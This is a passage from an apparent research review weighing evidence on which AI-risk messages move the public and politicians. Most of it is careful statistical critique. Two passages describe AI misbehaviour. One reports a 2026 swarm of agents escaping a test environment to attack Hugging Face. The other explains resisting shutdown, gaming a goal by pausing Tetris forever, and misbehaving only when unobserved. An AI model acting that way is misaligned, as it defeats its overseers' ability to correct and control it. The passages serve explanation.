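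The team used Google Trends, which measures the relative popularity of search terms, to follow the public's reaction. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked during the coverage of both teenagers, and in April 2023 after reports of a man's death in Belgium. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but hardly changed during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. They rose slightly in August 2025, which the team attributes to the much larger surge in searches about suicide.

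These searches are weak evidence about messages, because the gap between the two search terms partly reflects news events. People look up deaths they see on the news, and extinction warnings had no comparable event behind them. Some people searching may also have wanted the details of a case, or help for someone they knew, without any interest in regulation. The team warns that search patterns are volatile and don't reliably predict lasting mobilisation.

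Before the Raine case became news, 52% of parents in Seismic's earlier survey worried about their child forming a friendship with an AI, and 69% worried about a romantic relationship. They had some reason to worry. According to figures cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion (a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner), and one in three has confided something serious to one instead of to a person.

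The survey had a category called "Children & Relationships", but the message test had a theme on children and none on relationships between adults. In the survey, 60% of respondents said they were concerned about AI's effect on relationships, slightly more than the 57% who were concerned about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend "Children & Relationships" as one of two themes for engaging the public, but their ranking supports only the part about children. A campaign about lonely adults who fall in love with chatbots would need its own test.

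Later research offers some further support for child-safety messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a narrative in favour of safety guardrails that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. The narrative began with five current problems: harm to children, jobs, data centres, dehumanisation and privacy. The result fits the claim of bipartisan appeal, but it is unclear how much the mention of children contributed, because listeners heard it as part of a longer argument.

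*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out that Social Change Lab's British trial of March 2026 included no message about children and AI companions. Even so, the trial's researchers noticed a surge of anger about child safety in participants' written answers during the week when a scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images was at its height. Participants evidently raised the subject themselves in response to the news.

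If publicity can raise the appeal of a theme this quickly, the date of a test matters. The October 2025 ranking took place while the Raine case was fresh, so it can't be used to separate a lasting concern for children from the effect of one terrible case. A campaigner would want to see the same eighteen messages ranked again in a month with less news about the case.

### From a compelling message to political action

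Trippenbach and colleagues say their test was meant to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But nobody received a petition to sign, and without a control group the ranking cannot show how much any of the eighteen messages increased people's willingness to act.

Jobs was the winning theme, but people in the team's focus groups seldom connected a threat to their own job with politics, even though they cared deeply about jobs. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or otherwise protect their position. A jobs message could therefore be the most compelling of the eighteen and still lead readers to retrain rather than take political action. Messages about children may not have this weakness, since retraining can't protect a child, but the ranking doesn't test either possibility.

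The paper's statement that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public" is broader than its data support. The ranking shows only that American adults, choosing among short messages in October 2025, found three sentences about extinction less compelling than most of the alternatives. That is still a good reason not to open a leaflet for the general public with one of them.

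Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only a few of the many possible messages and used no images. Their wider survey covered five countries, mostly rich democracies, where people may see AI differently from people elsewhere. They offer psychological explanations for the public's lack of interest in extinction, and call for controlled studies to test them by measuring behaviour as well as attitudes. They do not list the message test's lack of a control group as a limitation, though it is the biggest obstacle to their conclusion about mobilisation.

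The team's professional interests are a reason for some caution about the results, but not too much. Communications specialists are more likely than most people to believe that a cause needs better messaging, and the people who expected extinction messages to do worse also oversaw their wording. But the team wants to reduce catastrophic risk, so it would gain nothing from steering campaigns away from a message that works. Repeating the test with three sentences supplied by supporters of extinction messages would address this concern.

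### Whether action on near harms would spread to catastrophic risk

People who worry mainly about catastrophe may also ask whether campaigns about jobs and children would make one less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues think they could. They argue that the public sees its various worries about AI as connected. When parents, workers and others press for action at once, they create what the team calls "policy demand", and legislators respond with laws that reach beyond the original grievance. In the team's view, the institutions set up under those laws can then deal with larger dangers too.

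Their main example is the outcry over chatbot-linked suicides, which had already led American state attorneys general to write to AI companies. Safety tests, audits, liability rules, transparency and whistleblower protection could help prevent such deaths. The team compares this process to the rise of environmental policy, in which separate disputes over air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single agenda. They offer the comparison as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a prediction.

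*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British precedent. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had pushed. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and public debate moved from individual bad posts to platform design. The Online Safety Act later gave platforms duties to moderate content and check ages, and it allows ministers and the regulator, Ofcom, to extend the rules without rewriting them from scratch.

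This precedent supports part of the argument, since one family's loss did help to produce a broad law that governments can expand. But the law has expanded within online harm, and extending it from chatbot companions to AI-designed weapons or loss of control would be a much bigger step. The post's author calls the overlap between the two kinds of regulation "the least proven claim here". The author also says that the Parkland school shooting led to enormous public pressure for gun control in the United States but no federal legislation. A fair assessment of the theory needs to count the campaigns that failed or stayed narrow as well as the successes.

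There is better evidence that worries about AI go together. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in their answers. Someone who worries a lot about one of the 16 is likely to worry about the others too. This suggests that a campaign about children would attract people who are open to hearing about other risks. It doesn't show that the campaign would make them more worried about those risks, because a general distrust of technology could produce the same pattern.

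The proposed laws also differ in how well they would carry over to catastrophic risks. Whistleblower protections could cover an engineer who reports any kind of danger. Liability is less suited to catastrophe, since a company can't pay for damage far greater than everything it owns. Safety testing falls in between. A regulator that checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't learn whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent, but it would have staff and legal powers, so a legislature could add a second test.

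Trippenbach and colleagues say none of this will happen unless campaigners deliberately connect the near harms to wider reform. They warn that the effort could stall at minor remedies, and that companies might fight back by portraying the whole subject as a moral panic.

Researchers could test the first step of the argument without waiting for a law. They could show a message about chatbots and children to a random group of people, then ask everyone in the study whether governments should restrict AI systems that might help build weapons or escape human control. If the message increased support for those restrictions, that would be the first direct evidence for the theory. If it increased support only for age limits on chatbots, campaigners would have to make the case about catastrophic risk separately.

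## Which harms move British adults to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI's harms with 3,467 British adults. It asked them how willing they were to act and, unlike Trippenbach and colleagues, also offered them a real petition to sign. Arguments about the environment ranked first and extinction ranked last. Jobs, the top theme in the American ranking, came well behind the environment.

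### The design

In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's director, Nadel (2025), had asked donors for about $52,700 to run message experiments in Britain and the United States, comparing harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The British trial was larger than planned. If the lab divided its participants evenly among the 11 arguments, about 315 people read each one, compared with 200 in the proposal.

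In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, the lab says the arguments included environmental effects, job losses, biased algorithms, more pervasive surveillance, and superintelligent AI leading to human extinction. The article doesn't give the wording of the texts or the time people spent on them. Neither does a LessWrong post that uses the trial to argue against opening with extinction.

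Neither account mentions a control group that read nothing, or read about something else. The lab calls the study a randomised controlled trial, which suggests there was one. It also used one in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), which compared five texts about protest with an unrelated text. But some researchers call any trial with a comparison group "controlled", and the ten other arguments would count as comparisons. Random assignment lets the lab rank the arguments with or without a control group, but without one the study can't show whether the lowest-ranked argument moved anyone.

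It also matters what people were willing to do. Someone who reads about data centres' water use and then says she would join a campaign may be thinking of a climate campaign she was already considering. That is less likely if the question was about AI regulation in general. The lab describes environmental impacts as "the strongest predictor of willingness to act", but this doesn't make clear which action people were asked about. The phrase could even describe a correlation, in which people who worry about AI's environmental effects are also readier to act.

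The lab has ties to the climate movement, so some readers may distrust a finding that environmental harm moves people most. According to its application on Manifund, its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. But the application was aimed at AI safety campaigners and their donors, many of whom would have preferred a strong result for messages about human extinction. Preregistration is a further safeguard against bias.

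### What a score of 14 means

The LessWrong post reports the results on an index that runs up to 100. Environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, relationship harms 38 and extinction 14. The lab must have rescaled the results to set the highest score to 100, since no text makes everyone willing to act. The scores are therefore not percentages of people willing to act.

There are several ways to do that. The commonest method gives the best message 100 and the worst 0, and spreads the rest between them. Extinction came last and still scored 14, so the lab can't have applied this method to a single outcome. Another method divides each message's effect by the largest effect:

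score = 100 × (effect of this message / effect of the strongest message).

On this reading, the extinction text moved people about a seventh as far as the environmental text did. How far that is in raw units depends on how far the environmental text moved people, which the index doesn't show. The table shows two invented cases, with willingness to act measured from 0 to 100.

| Harm | Index score | Effect if the environmental text added 5 points | Effect if it added 10 points |
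| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | 100 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Job loss | 58 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Relationships | 38 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Extinction | 14 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

With 315 people per text and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference between two texts is about 3.9 points. In the 5-point case, only the gap between the environment and extinction texts is too large to attribute to chance. The job-loss text would be indistinguishable from the extinction text, even though it scores four times as high on the index. In the 10-point case, the environment and job-loss texts would both have a clearly larger effect than the extinction text. The lab could not distinguish the extinction text's effect from zero in either case.

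The lab might instead have averaged several outcomes, each scored from 0 for the worst text to 100 for the best. With five outcomes, an extinction text that came last on four and scored 70 on the fifth would average 14. This score wouldn't show whether the text did better than no text at all, and a gap of 86 points between two texts could represent a tiny difference in people's answers.

Neither the Truthout article nor the LessWrong post gives raw differences or margins of error, so the order of the harms is more informative than the distances between them. Even the order is uncertain in the middle. Eleven arguments make 55 pairs, and if all eleven worked equally well, nearly three pairs would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, on average. The top and bottom places are the most likely to stay the same if the trial were repeated. Extinction also came last in the American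 ranking, which used a different method.

### Signatures on a real petition

According to the LessWrong post, more than a quarter of participants (at least 867 people) had signed a petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. The post's author uses this figure to show that the trial measured more than hypothetical intentions, which are weaker evidence of willingness to act.

The overall rate can't show which harms made people sign, however. That would require comparing the rates for each text, which neither account gives. For example, 35% might have signed after reading about the environment and 15% after reading about extinction, or the rates might have been about the same for every text. Many participants might have signed even if they had read nothing, because most Britons already favour regulation. In an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after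 'doomsday' warnings*, 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less.

The trial was also too small to detect modest differences in signing. If about 26% of people signed, the margin of error on the difference between two texts was roughly 6.9 percentage points. Real differences may well be smaller. In the protest trial, the most effective text raised click-throughs to a real petition or a tool for contacting MPs by 2 points. Reducing the margin for AI petitions to 2 points would take about 3,700 readers per text, more than the whole trial had.

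The protest trial also shows why a willingness index is a poor substitute for signatures. All five texts improved attitudes to protest rights, and three made people more willing to act, but only one changed what people did. The AI trial may not show the same decline from attitudes to action. Still, the environmental text's score of 100 summarises willingness to act, and that text may not have won the most signatures.

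### Anger, nearness and concern for others

According to the LessWrong post, the lab found that three things move people from concern to action: anger, a sense that the harm is arriving now, and concern for other people, especially those they feel responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, according to the post. In Truthout, the lab makes the weaker claim that anger was the emotion "most strongly associated with action".

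These findings are correlations, because the lab could randomly assign arguments but not anger. People who distrust technology companies are probably both angrier when they read about AI and readier to sign a petition against it, which would link anger to action even if anger had no effect. To test anger properly, researchers would have to write two versions of the same argument, one more infuriating than the other, and check whether readers of the more infuriating version acted more. In the protest trial, the injustice text, which presented the policing of protest as unfair, made people no more willing to act than the unrelated text did. If unfairness makes people angry, this is some evidence against the theory that anger leads to action, although the lab's summary doesn't include how angry the text made them.

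The effect of nearness is similarly hard to separate from other differences. Environmental damage and extinction differ in when they might happen, but also in how familiar they are, how easy they are to picture and whether anyone can do anything about them locally. The lab's scores suggest that timing is only part of the explanation, since relationship harms scored just 38 even though chatbots are already affecting people's relationships. Giving people the same extinction argument with different dates would isolate the effect of timing.

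*Every recommendation has been stress-tested*, Safe to Say's description of a messaging service for AI campaigners, draws the broader lesson that a harm can be on people's minds without moving them to act. Its best example is job displacement, which the lab says people mention most often unprompted. Messages about a familiar worry may have less effect because they add less to what people already know. Someone who already fears for her job learns little from a text about job loss, but one about a data centre's water use may tell her something new. If that explains the result, the advantage of environmental messages could shrink as the subject becomes better known.

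### The case against opening with extinction

The LessWrong post notes that AI companies lobby throughout a law's life. They can delay rules before anyone writes them, weaken them during drafting and get them repealed after they pass. The author thinks an organised public is one of the few forces that could push back for that long. The post cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy. But the author argues that money wins when an issue is technical and obscure, and that votes count for more once people argue about it at local meetings and elections.

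The author argues that if the campaign needs a large and lasting public, it should begin with the harms that move many people to act, and the British trial suggests that extinction isn't one of them. Campaigners would lead with harms such as environmental costs, dangers to children and lost livelihoods, and experts would turn the resulting pressure into workable rules. The author doesn't ask anyone to stop working on extinction or to deny the risk, and treats the order as a matter of tactics. Engagious similarly recommend starting with current problems, then moving to emerging ones and only then to catastrophe.

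The trial supports the first half of this advice better than the second. It found arguments about extinction weaker than arguments about other harms, but it didn't test whether reading about water use first makes people more receptive to a warning about extinction. It might, or it might lead them to conclude that the campaign is about water. The lab could test this by giving people the same two paragraphs in different orders, with the same petition.

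Environmental anger may also produce laws that don't stop companies from training dangerous models. The lab favours data centres as a target because each one needs planning, zoning and water approvals that officials can refuse. Its best example is Zeewolde, a Dutch town where Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data centre in 2021. Residents petitioned and protested, lost the council vote that December, and then won a council majority for an anti-data-centre party. Meta gave up in July 2022, and the Netherlands restricted the largest data centres to two sites. The campaign defeated a powerful company, but the resulting rule governs where companies may build, so a developer can comply with it and train a dangerous model somewhere else.

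### Evidence that extinction warnings can mobilise

The LessWrong post suggests that the turnout of about 300 at PauseAI's London march reflects the trial's result. The march is a poor test of extinction messages because it wasn't only about extinction. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, and the crowd was worried about labour, art and democracy as well as safety. One of Pull the Plug's founders said that present harms and future dangers "don't have to be played out against each other". Pull the Plug put attendance over the whole day at 500, while a PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen people.

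Extinction campaigners can now give a better answer by pointing to events since the trial. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the website Hugging Face, and in September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to a news report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, so the warning wasn't the only reason people signed up. A survey text also can't easily reproduce the effect of an insider resigning.

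Still, those sign-ups show a limit of the trial, which measured how ordinary British adults respond on average. A movement also depends on a small number of people who volunteer regularly. Suppose an extinction message leaves almost everyone unmoved but turns one reader in a thousand into an organiser. Among 315 readers, the lab would expect about 0.3 organisers, and the message would look like a failure. The average should matter to a campaign that needs a million signatures, but a group that needs a thousand volunteers might reasonably choose the message most likely to recruit them.

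The public may also be changing. In the Opinium poll, almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. People are unreliable judges of why they changed their habits, and using a chatbot less often puts no pressure on a government. But 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there are stronger safeguards, and a further 18% wanted to end it. The extinction message might still have finished last if the lab had run its trial in the same month as the poll, but the trial's March 2026 result predates the Hugging Face attack and is weak evidence of how the message would have done after it.

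### Members of Parliament as an audience

ControlAI's work is the strongest example of extinction arguments persuading politicians. The group says more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties support its calls for stronger safeguards on advanced AI, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. A team of three won this support, according to the LessWrong post.

The number is impressive for such a small team, but it isn't a treatment effect. Parliament's two houses have well over a thousand members, and to judge the argument, we would need to know how many of them ControlAI approached and how many already agreed. Parliamentarians can also back safeguards because they fear cyberattacks, for example, without accepting that AI might kill everyone. Supporting a campaign's calls is also easier than voting against one's party. The post itself describes the British government's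 AI bill as stalled.

None of this contradicts the trial. A parliamentarian in a meeting can question the evidence, ask staff to check it and act on the answer, whereas a survey participant reads a short text and is offered a petition. So results from the public shouldn't lead ControlAI to drop an argument that seems to be working in private. They are more useful for predicting what constituents will write to their MPs about.

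To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign MPs to receive a briefing on extinction or one on near-term harms, then count how many in each group back the same safeguards. Even if all 650 MPs took part, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be 4.6 percentage points, assuming about 10% backed the safeguards. Researchers could find out whether one argument was far better than the other, but probably not whether it was slightly better.

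Arguments also reach politicians second-hand. Safe to Say, a service that uses models to simulate staffers, claims that a campaigner's points pass through about three people before they reach a decision-maker. In its example, a complaint about AI companies' election spending is reduced to "some people want to ban tech companies from donating". Because the staffers are simulated, the example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. The conclusion of an extinction argument might survive retelling unusually well because it is so short, but the reasons for believing it would be lost first.

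Public pressure can change what politicians offer even if it doesn't change their minds about the risk. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) warns that such pressure is more likely to make AI policy reactive, as politicians try to keep up with public opinion. The article takes AI's extreme risks seriously, but the agenda it proposes for Labour focuses on sharing AI's economic gains, reducing companies' climate footprint and protecting workers. A government could do all three without requiring developers to show that they can control their systems.

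## Randomised tests of messages about jobs and the environment

Two large experiments compared practical-harm messages with no message at all, which the American ranking did not do. In one, a paragraph about AI's energy use made Americans much more pessimistic about AI's effect on the environment, but only slightly more supportive of regulating AI companies. In the other, a speech about job losses raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but barely changed people's willingness to sign a petition.

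### A paragraph about AI's energy use

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific to five groups of about 430. Two groups read a negative text, which warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. Two read a positive text about how AI could cut energy use in buildings. One version of each text cited a scientist and the other a news article. The control group read nothing.

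Everyone then answered on scales from −100 to +100. The table combines the scientist and news versions and gives intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Control average | Effect of negative texts (95% interval) | Effect of positive texts (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact on the environment | 8.5 | −29.4 (−35.8 to −23.0) | +20.5 (14.4 to 26.7) |
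| AI's impact on humanity | 32.8 | −10.5 (−16.9 to −4.1) | +1.8 (−4.5 to 8.1) |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | +5.4 (−0.1 to 11.0) | −4.2 (−9.8 to 1.4) |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | −6.3 (−12.0 to −0.5) | +15.4 (9.8 to 21.1) |
| Expected change in own chatbot use | 25.9 | −9.3 (−13.1 to −5.6) | −0.6 (−4.2 to 3.1) |

The negative texts moved the belief about the environment by almost 15% of the scale, or about half a standard deviation. They moved support for regulation by less than 3%, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The control group already leaned towards regulation, but its average of 41.7 left plenty of room for support to rise.

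The evidence for the effect on regulation is also weaker than the abstract suggests. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the effect's direction in advance, so they used a one-sided test, which counts only a change in that direction and gives a P value of 0.027. A two-sided test gives 0.053. Both P values come from a model that adjusts for participants' characteristics, such as age and trust in scientists. Without the adjustment, the effect on regulation is 4.9 points with a two-sided P value of 0.10, and the fall in support for subsidies shrinks to 3.6 points and could easily be due to chance. The fall in support for subsidies also loses statistical significance under the preregistered rule for excluding inattentive participants, which the team had relaxed because the control group failed the attention check more often.

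The difference between the negative and positive texts is much more certain, at nearly 10 points in support for regulation. So what people read about AI's energy use affects their support for regulation, but a campaigner can't count on a large gain from the warning alone.

Positive texts raised support for subsidies by 15 points, far more than either kind of text moved support for regulation. This is probably because the positive text was about saving energy in buildings and the subsidy was for technology that does this. The negative text described electricity demand, while the regulation question was about "stricter environmental regulation" in general. A text about data centres followed by a question about limits on data centres might have produced a larger effect.

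People who read about electricity also became more pessimistic about AI's impact on humanity, and this effect remains without the adjustment, at 7.7 points. The result doesn't necessarily support the hope that worry about a near harm will spread to larger ones, because someone who has just read that AI will make climate change harder to fight could reasonably give that answer without thinking about any other danger. The survey also had no question about losing control of AI.

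Reading any of the texts made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by 4 to 5 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants hadn't tried to reconcile AI's energy use with its potential to save energy before. This fits the idea that environmental messages did well in the British trial because they told people something new. But the American study offered no petition, so we can't tell from it whether such messages lead people to act.

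The messenger made a detectable difference to only one outcome, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. The negative text raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when it cited a scientist and by 3.3 points when it cited the news. The margin of error on that 4.3-point gap is more than 6 points, so a scientist could still be a noticeably better messenger, but the result gives campaigners little reason to put much effort into finding one.

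### A politician's speech about jobs

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, or no speech. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and made both promises.

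Before any speech, about two-thirds of respondents expected AI to reduce employment, although only 24% knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction. Respondents were asked about employment only before the speeches, so the survey can't show whether the speeches changed that belief. Afterwards, they were asked whether politicians should intervene and to give two arguments for or against intervention.

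| Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from the control group, and all but the last are statistically significant. The pessimistic speech raised support for intervention from 64% in the control group to about 71%, a respectable effect for three paragraphs of text. The 12-point rise in mentions of job losses is less impressive, because people had just read that argument and had to answer questions about the speech before continuing.

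The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, although Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar in the three countries. The gap of about 8 points between Italy and Germany has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The average across the three countries may therefore not apply to Germany.

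Wanting politicians to act did not translate into wanting the remedies in the speech. Among respondents who passed an attention check, support for constraints on big technology companies rose by 2.5 points after the pessimistic speech and 2.4 after the optimistic one. Support for redistribution, which included minimum wages and unemployment benefits, rose by 2.7 points after either speech. The warning about job losses is unlikely to explain these increases, since similar ones followed praise of AI. Perhaps any speech makes people think harder about policy and select more options. However, support for one specific remedy, a tax on robots, was higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

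The petitions are a closer test of mobilisation. Respondents could choose an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic petition on Change.org, or none. The optimistic and balanced speeches reduced mobilisation potential. The paper's subtitle attributes this effect to politicising AI in general, but the pessimistic speech had no detectable effect. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3 for that speech.

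The balanced speech made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to sign a petition. Nearly all of the drop in signing came from the optimistic petition, which a campaign to protect workers wouldn't want anyone to sign, so the result isn't a good reason for campaigners never to admit that AI has benefits.

Retired people and others without a job to lose may have been the most responsive. After the pessimistic speech, willingness to sign rose by 6.7 points among people over 65 and 5.1 points among people not in employment, education or training. These were two of a dozen subgroups, so either result could be due to chance. But jobs messages also did especially well among older parents in the American ranking, and none of the speeches made working-age respondents more worried about losing their own jobs. Perhaps people respond because they see job losses as a problem for their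 children or their country.

Nearly 43% of the whole sample chose a petition they said they would sign, but only about 3%, or 320 people, signed one at the end of the survey. The researchers couldn't link signatures to the speeches, so nobody knows whether the warning led anyone to sign. In the British trial, a quarter or more signed, but signing was probably not equally easy in the two surveys. In this one, people had to follow a link to another website.

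About two months later, the team surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again and found no difference in demand for intervention between those who had read different speeches. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for comparing two of them was nearly 5 points. The second survey could therefore have missed an effect that had halved, but probably not one that had kept its full strength. Battiston and colleagues note that Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened between the two surveys.

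### Why AI has not polarised voters

Battiston and colleagues wanted to explain why party leaders rarely mentioned AI in their Facebook posts and election programmes, even though most voters wanted them to act. Their main answer is that arguments about AI make people's views more moderate. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic. The pessimistic and balanced speeches increased mentions of job losses mainly among people who had started out optimistic. Among those willing to sign a petition, the balanced speech raised the share choosing the balanced one by 6.1 percentage points.

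A populist party would find little here that sets its supporters against everyone else. Fear of automation also does little to increase demand for the established parties' usual remedies. Nobody yet knows who will gain and who will lose from AI, so a party can't be sure which voters it would be defending.

This explanation is plausible for late 2024, but the fictitious politician belonged to no party, and a party label is what would be most likely to polarise people. If a real Republican and a real Democrat gave the two speeches, voters might follow their own side instead of weighing both arguments. The team also defined polarisation by how often people chose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions over the balanced one. This measures how extreme people's choices are, and it can stay low while the parties' supporters move apart.

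### Learning about a harm and living through it

According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), the political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv found in an experiment on more than 1,500 American workers that expert comments about AI changed people's opinions, but working for an "AI boss" did not. This complicates Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people act on what feels close to them.

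The workers did small paid tasks online in early 2023. Either an algorithm or a named human supposedly assigned each of them to a $3 job they wanted or a $1 job they didn't. In fact everyone did the same work, rating eight comments. The comments were mostly about AI's benefits for some workers, mostly about its risks for others, and about fashion for the rest. Four to seven days later, in a seemingly unrelated survey, they were asked whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as granting parole and allocating food stamps.

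Workers managed by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on algorithms in government barely changed, even if the algorithm had turned them down for the better job. The estimated effect was at most 0.010 on an index of support, while positive comments moved the index by about 0.044. Comments about risks, such as racial bias, lowered support. King's College London reports that people also changed their minds when the information contradicted their earlier beliefs.

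Losing a $2 bonus is a small harm, and someone denied parole by an algorithm might well draw political conclusions from the experience. Still, the result matches Seismic's focus groups, where people seldom connected threats to their jobs with politics. It suggests that campaigners can't rely on personal experience alone to persuade people and have to explain why a private grievance is a matter for government.

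The comments' effect also lasted for days, whereas the political speeches had no detectable effect after two months. This may be partly because the workers had to judge each comment and say which was the most persuasive, which takes more attention than most people give a leaflet.

Studies that compare a broad story of risk with a broad story of progress find differences too, but they show less about any one harm. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments, in which an article about progress raised trust in AI compared with one about risk. When people talked to a chatbot instead, the framing worked only indirectly, by reducing fear. The researchers call the effects of framing and design "modest but systematic". An earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found more support for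 AI after a "social progress" text than after a "Pandora's box" text, while pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. These differences may come from the hopeful text or the fearful one, so neither comparison shows the effect of a warning on its own.

### Comparing these effects with those of extinction messages

In one experiment, a speech about jobs raised demand for intervention by about 7 percentage points; in the other, a text about energy raised support for regulation by less than 3% of the scale. Practical-harm messages can therefore change policy views, at least for a few minutes. Neither experiment found that these messages led to action.

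These numbers are hard to compare with those from the Zurich experiments, in which extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about 6% of a five-point scale. The energy text moved its target belief more than twice as far, but it told participants that AI could use as much electricity as Ireland, which made the question about AI's effect on the environment easy to answer. The Zurich participants had to judge whether AI could cause a catastrophe that has never happened. The Zurich article also has no policy results to compare, and the British trial's index scores don't show how large each argument's effect was.

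For a fair comparison, researchers could take the pessimistic speech and replace the sentences about lost jobs with sentences about losing control of AI, keeping the speaker, the length and the promise to protect people. The choice of outcome question would matter just as much. A question about environmental rules favours the energy text and one about taxing robots favours the jobs speech, whereas "Should politicians intervene?" applies to either danger.

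The test would need to be large. Suppose the jobs speech again raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points and the extinction speech raised it by half as much. With about 2,700 people reading each speech, as in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the test would have slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

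## Long-form arguments for extinction risk

The extinction warnings in the American ranking were each about a sentence long, which is a hard test for a claim that many people associate with films. Supporters of these warnings think people are persuaded once they hear the reasoning. Several studies of talks, articles and conversations seem to support this, but most had no control group. The best exception is a 2023 experiment in which full-length articles about catastrophic AI risk raised support for regulation.

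### What a slogan leaves out

The slogan "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" states a conclusion without giving a reason to believe it. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes two objections that he kept hearing from friends and family. Some said that people have always feared new technology and the disasters never came. Others said that a machine has no desires, so it has no reason to turn on anyone. A writer would need something longer than a slogan, such as a page of text, to try to answer either objection.

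The texts Wilson used in his pilot study answer the second objection in several steps. Developers give an AI system a goal, and the system may pursue it too literally. One program meant to avoid losing at Tetris learned to pause the game forever just before it would have lost. Some intermediate steps, such as getting more computing power or avoiding being switched off, help with almost any goal, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. So a system could resist a shutdown without hating anyone or wanting to live. Developers can train away the bad behaviour they see, but a capable system may learn to misbehave only when it won't get caught. If governments and companies have by then given such systems control of their finances and military strategy, they may be unable to take it back.

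People can dispute any of these steps, and someone who accepts most of them might still expect fraud and accidents instead of extinction. But a reader who has followed the argument can work out which step seems wrong. Wilson concluded from his conversations that most sceptics were unconvinced mainly because they didn't know what the risks were. If so, an explanation should have the largest effect on people who are new to the subject.

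### The Harvard book talk

At a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, newcomers changed their survey answers the most. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares also wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which compares the audience's answers just before and just after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

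This audience was very worried to begin with. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 40–60%, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question without that assumption.

After the event, the Harvard median moved up to the 60–80% range. That makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven broad ranges and 61% chose the same one both times. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already at 93% and rose to 96%, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

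| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
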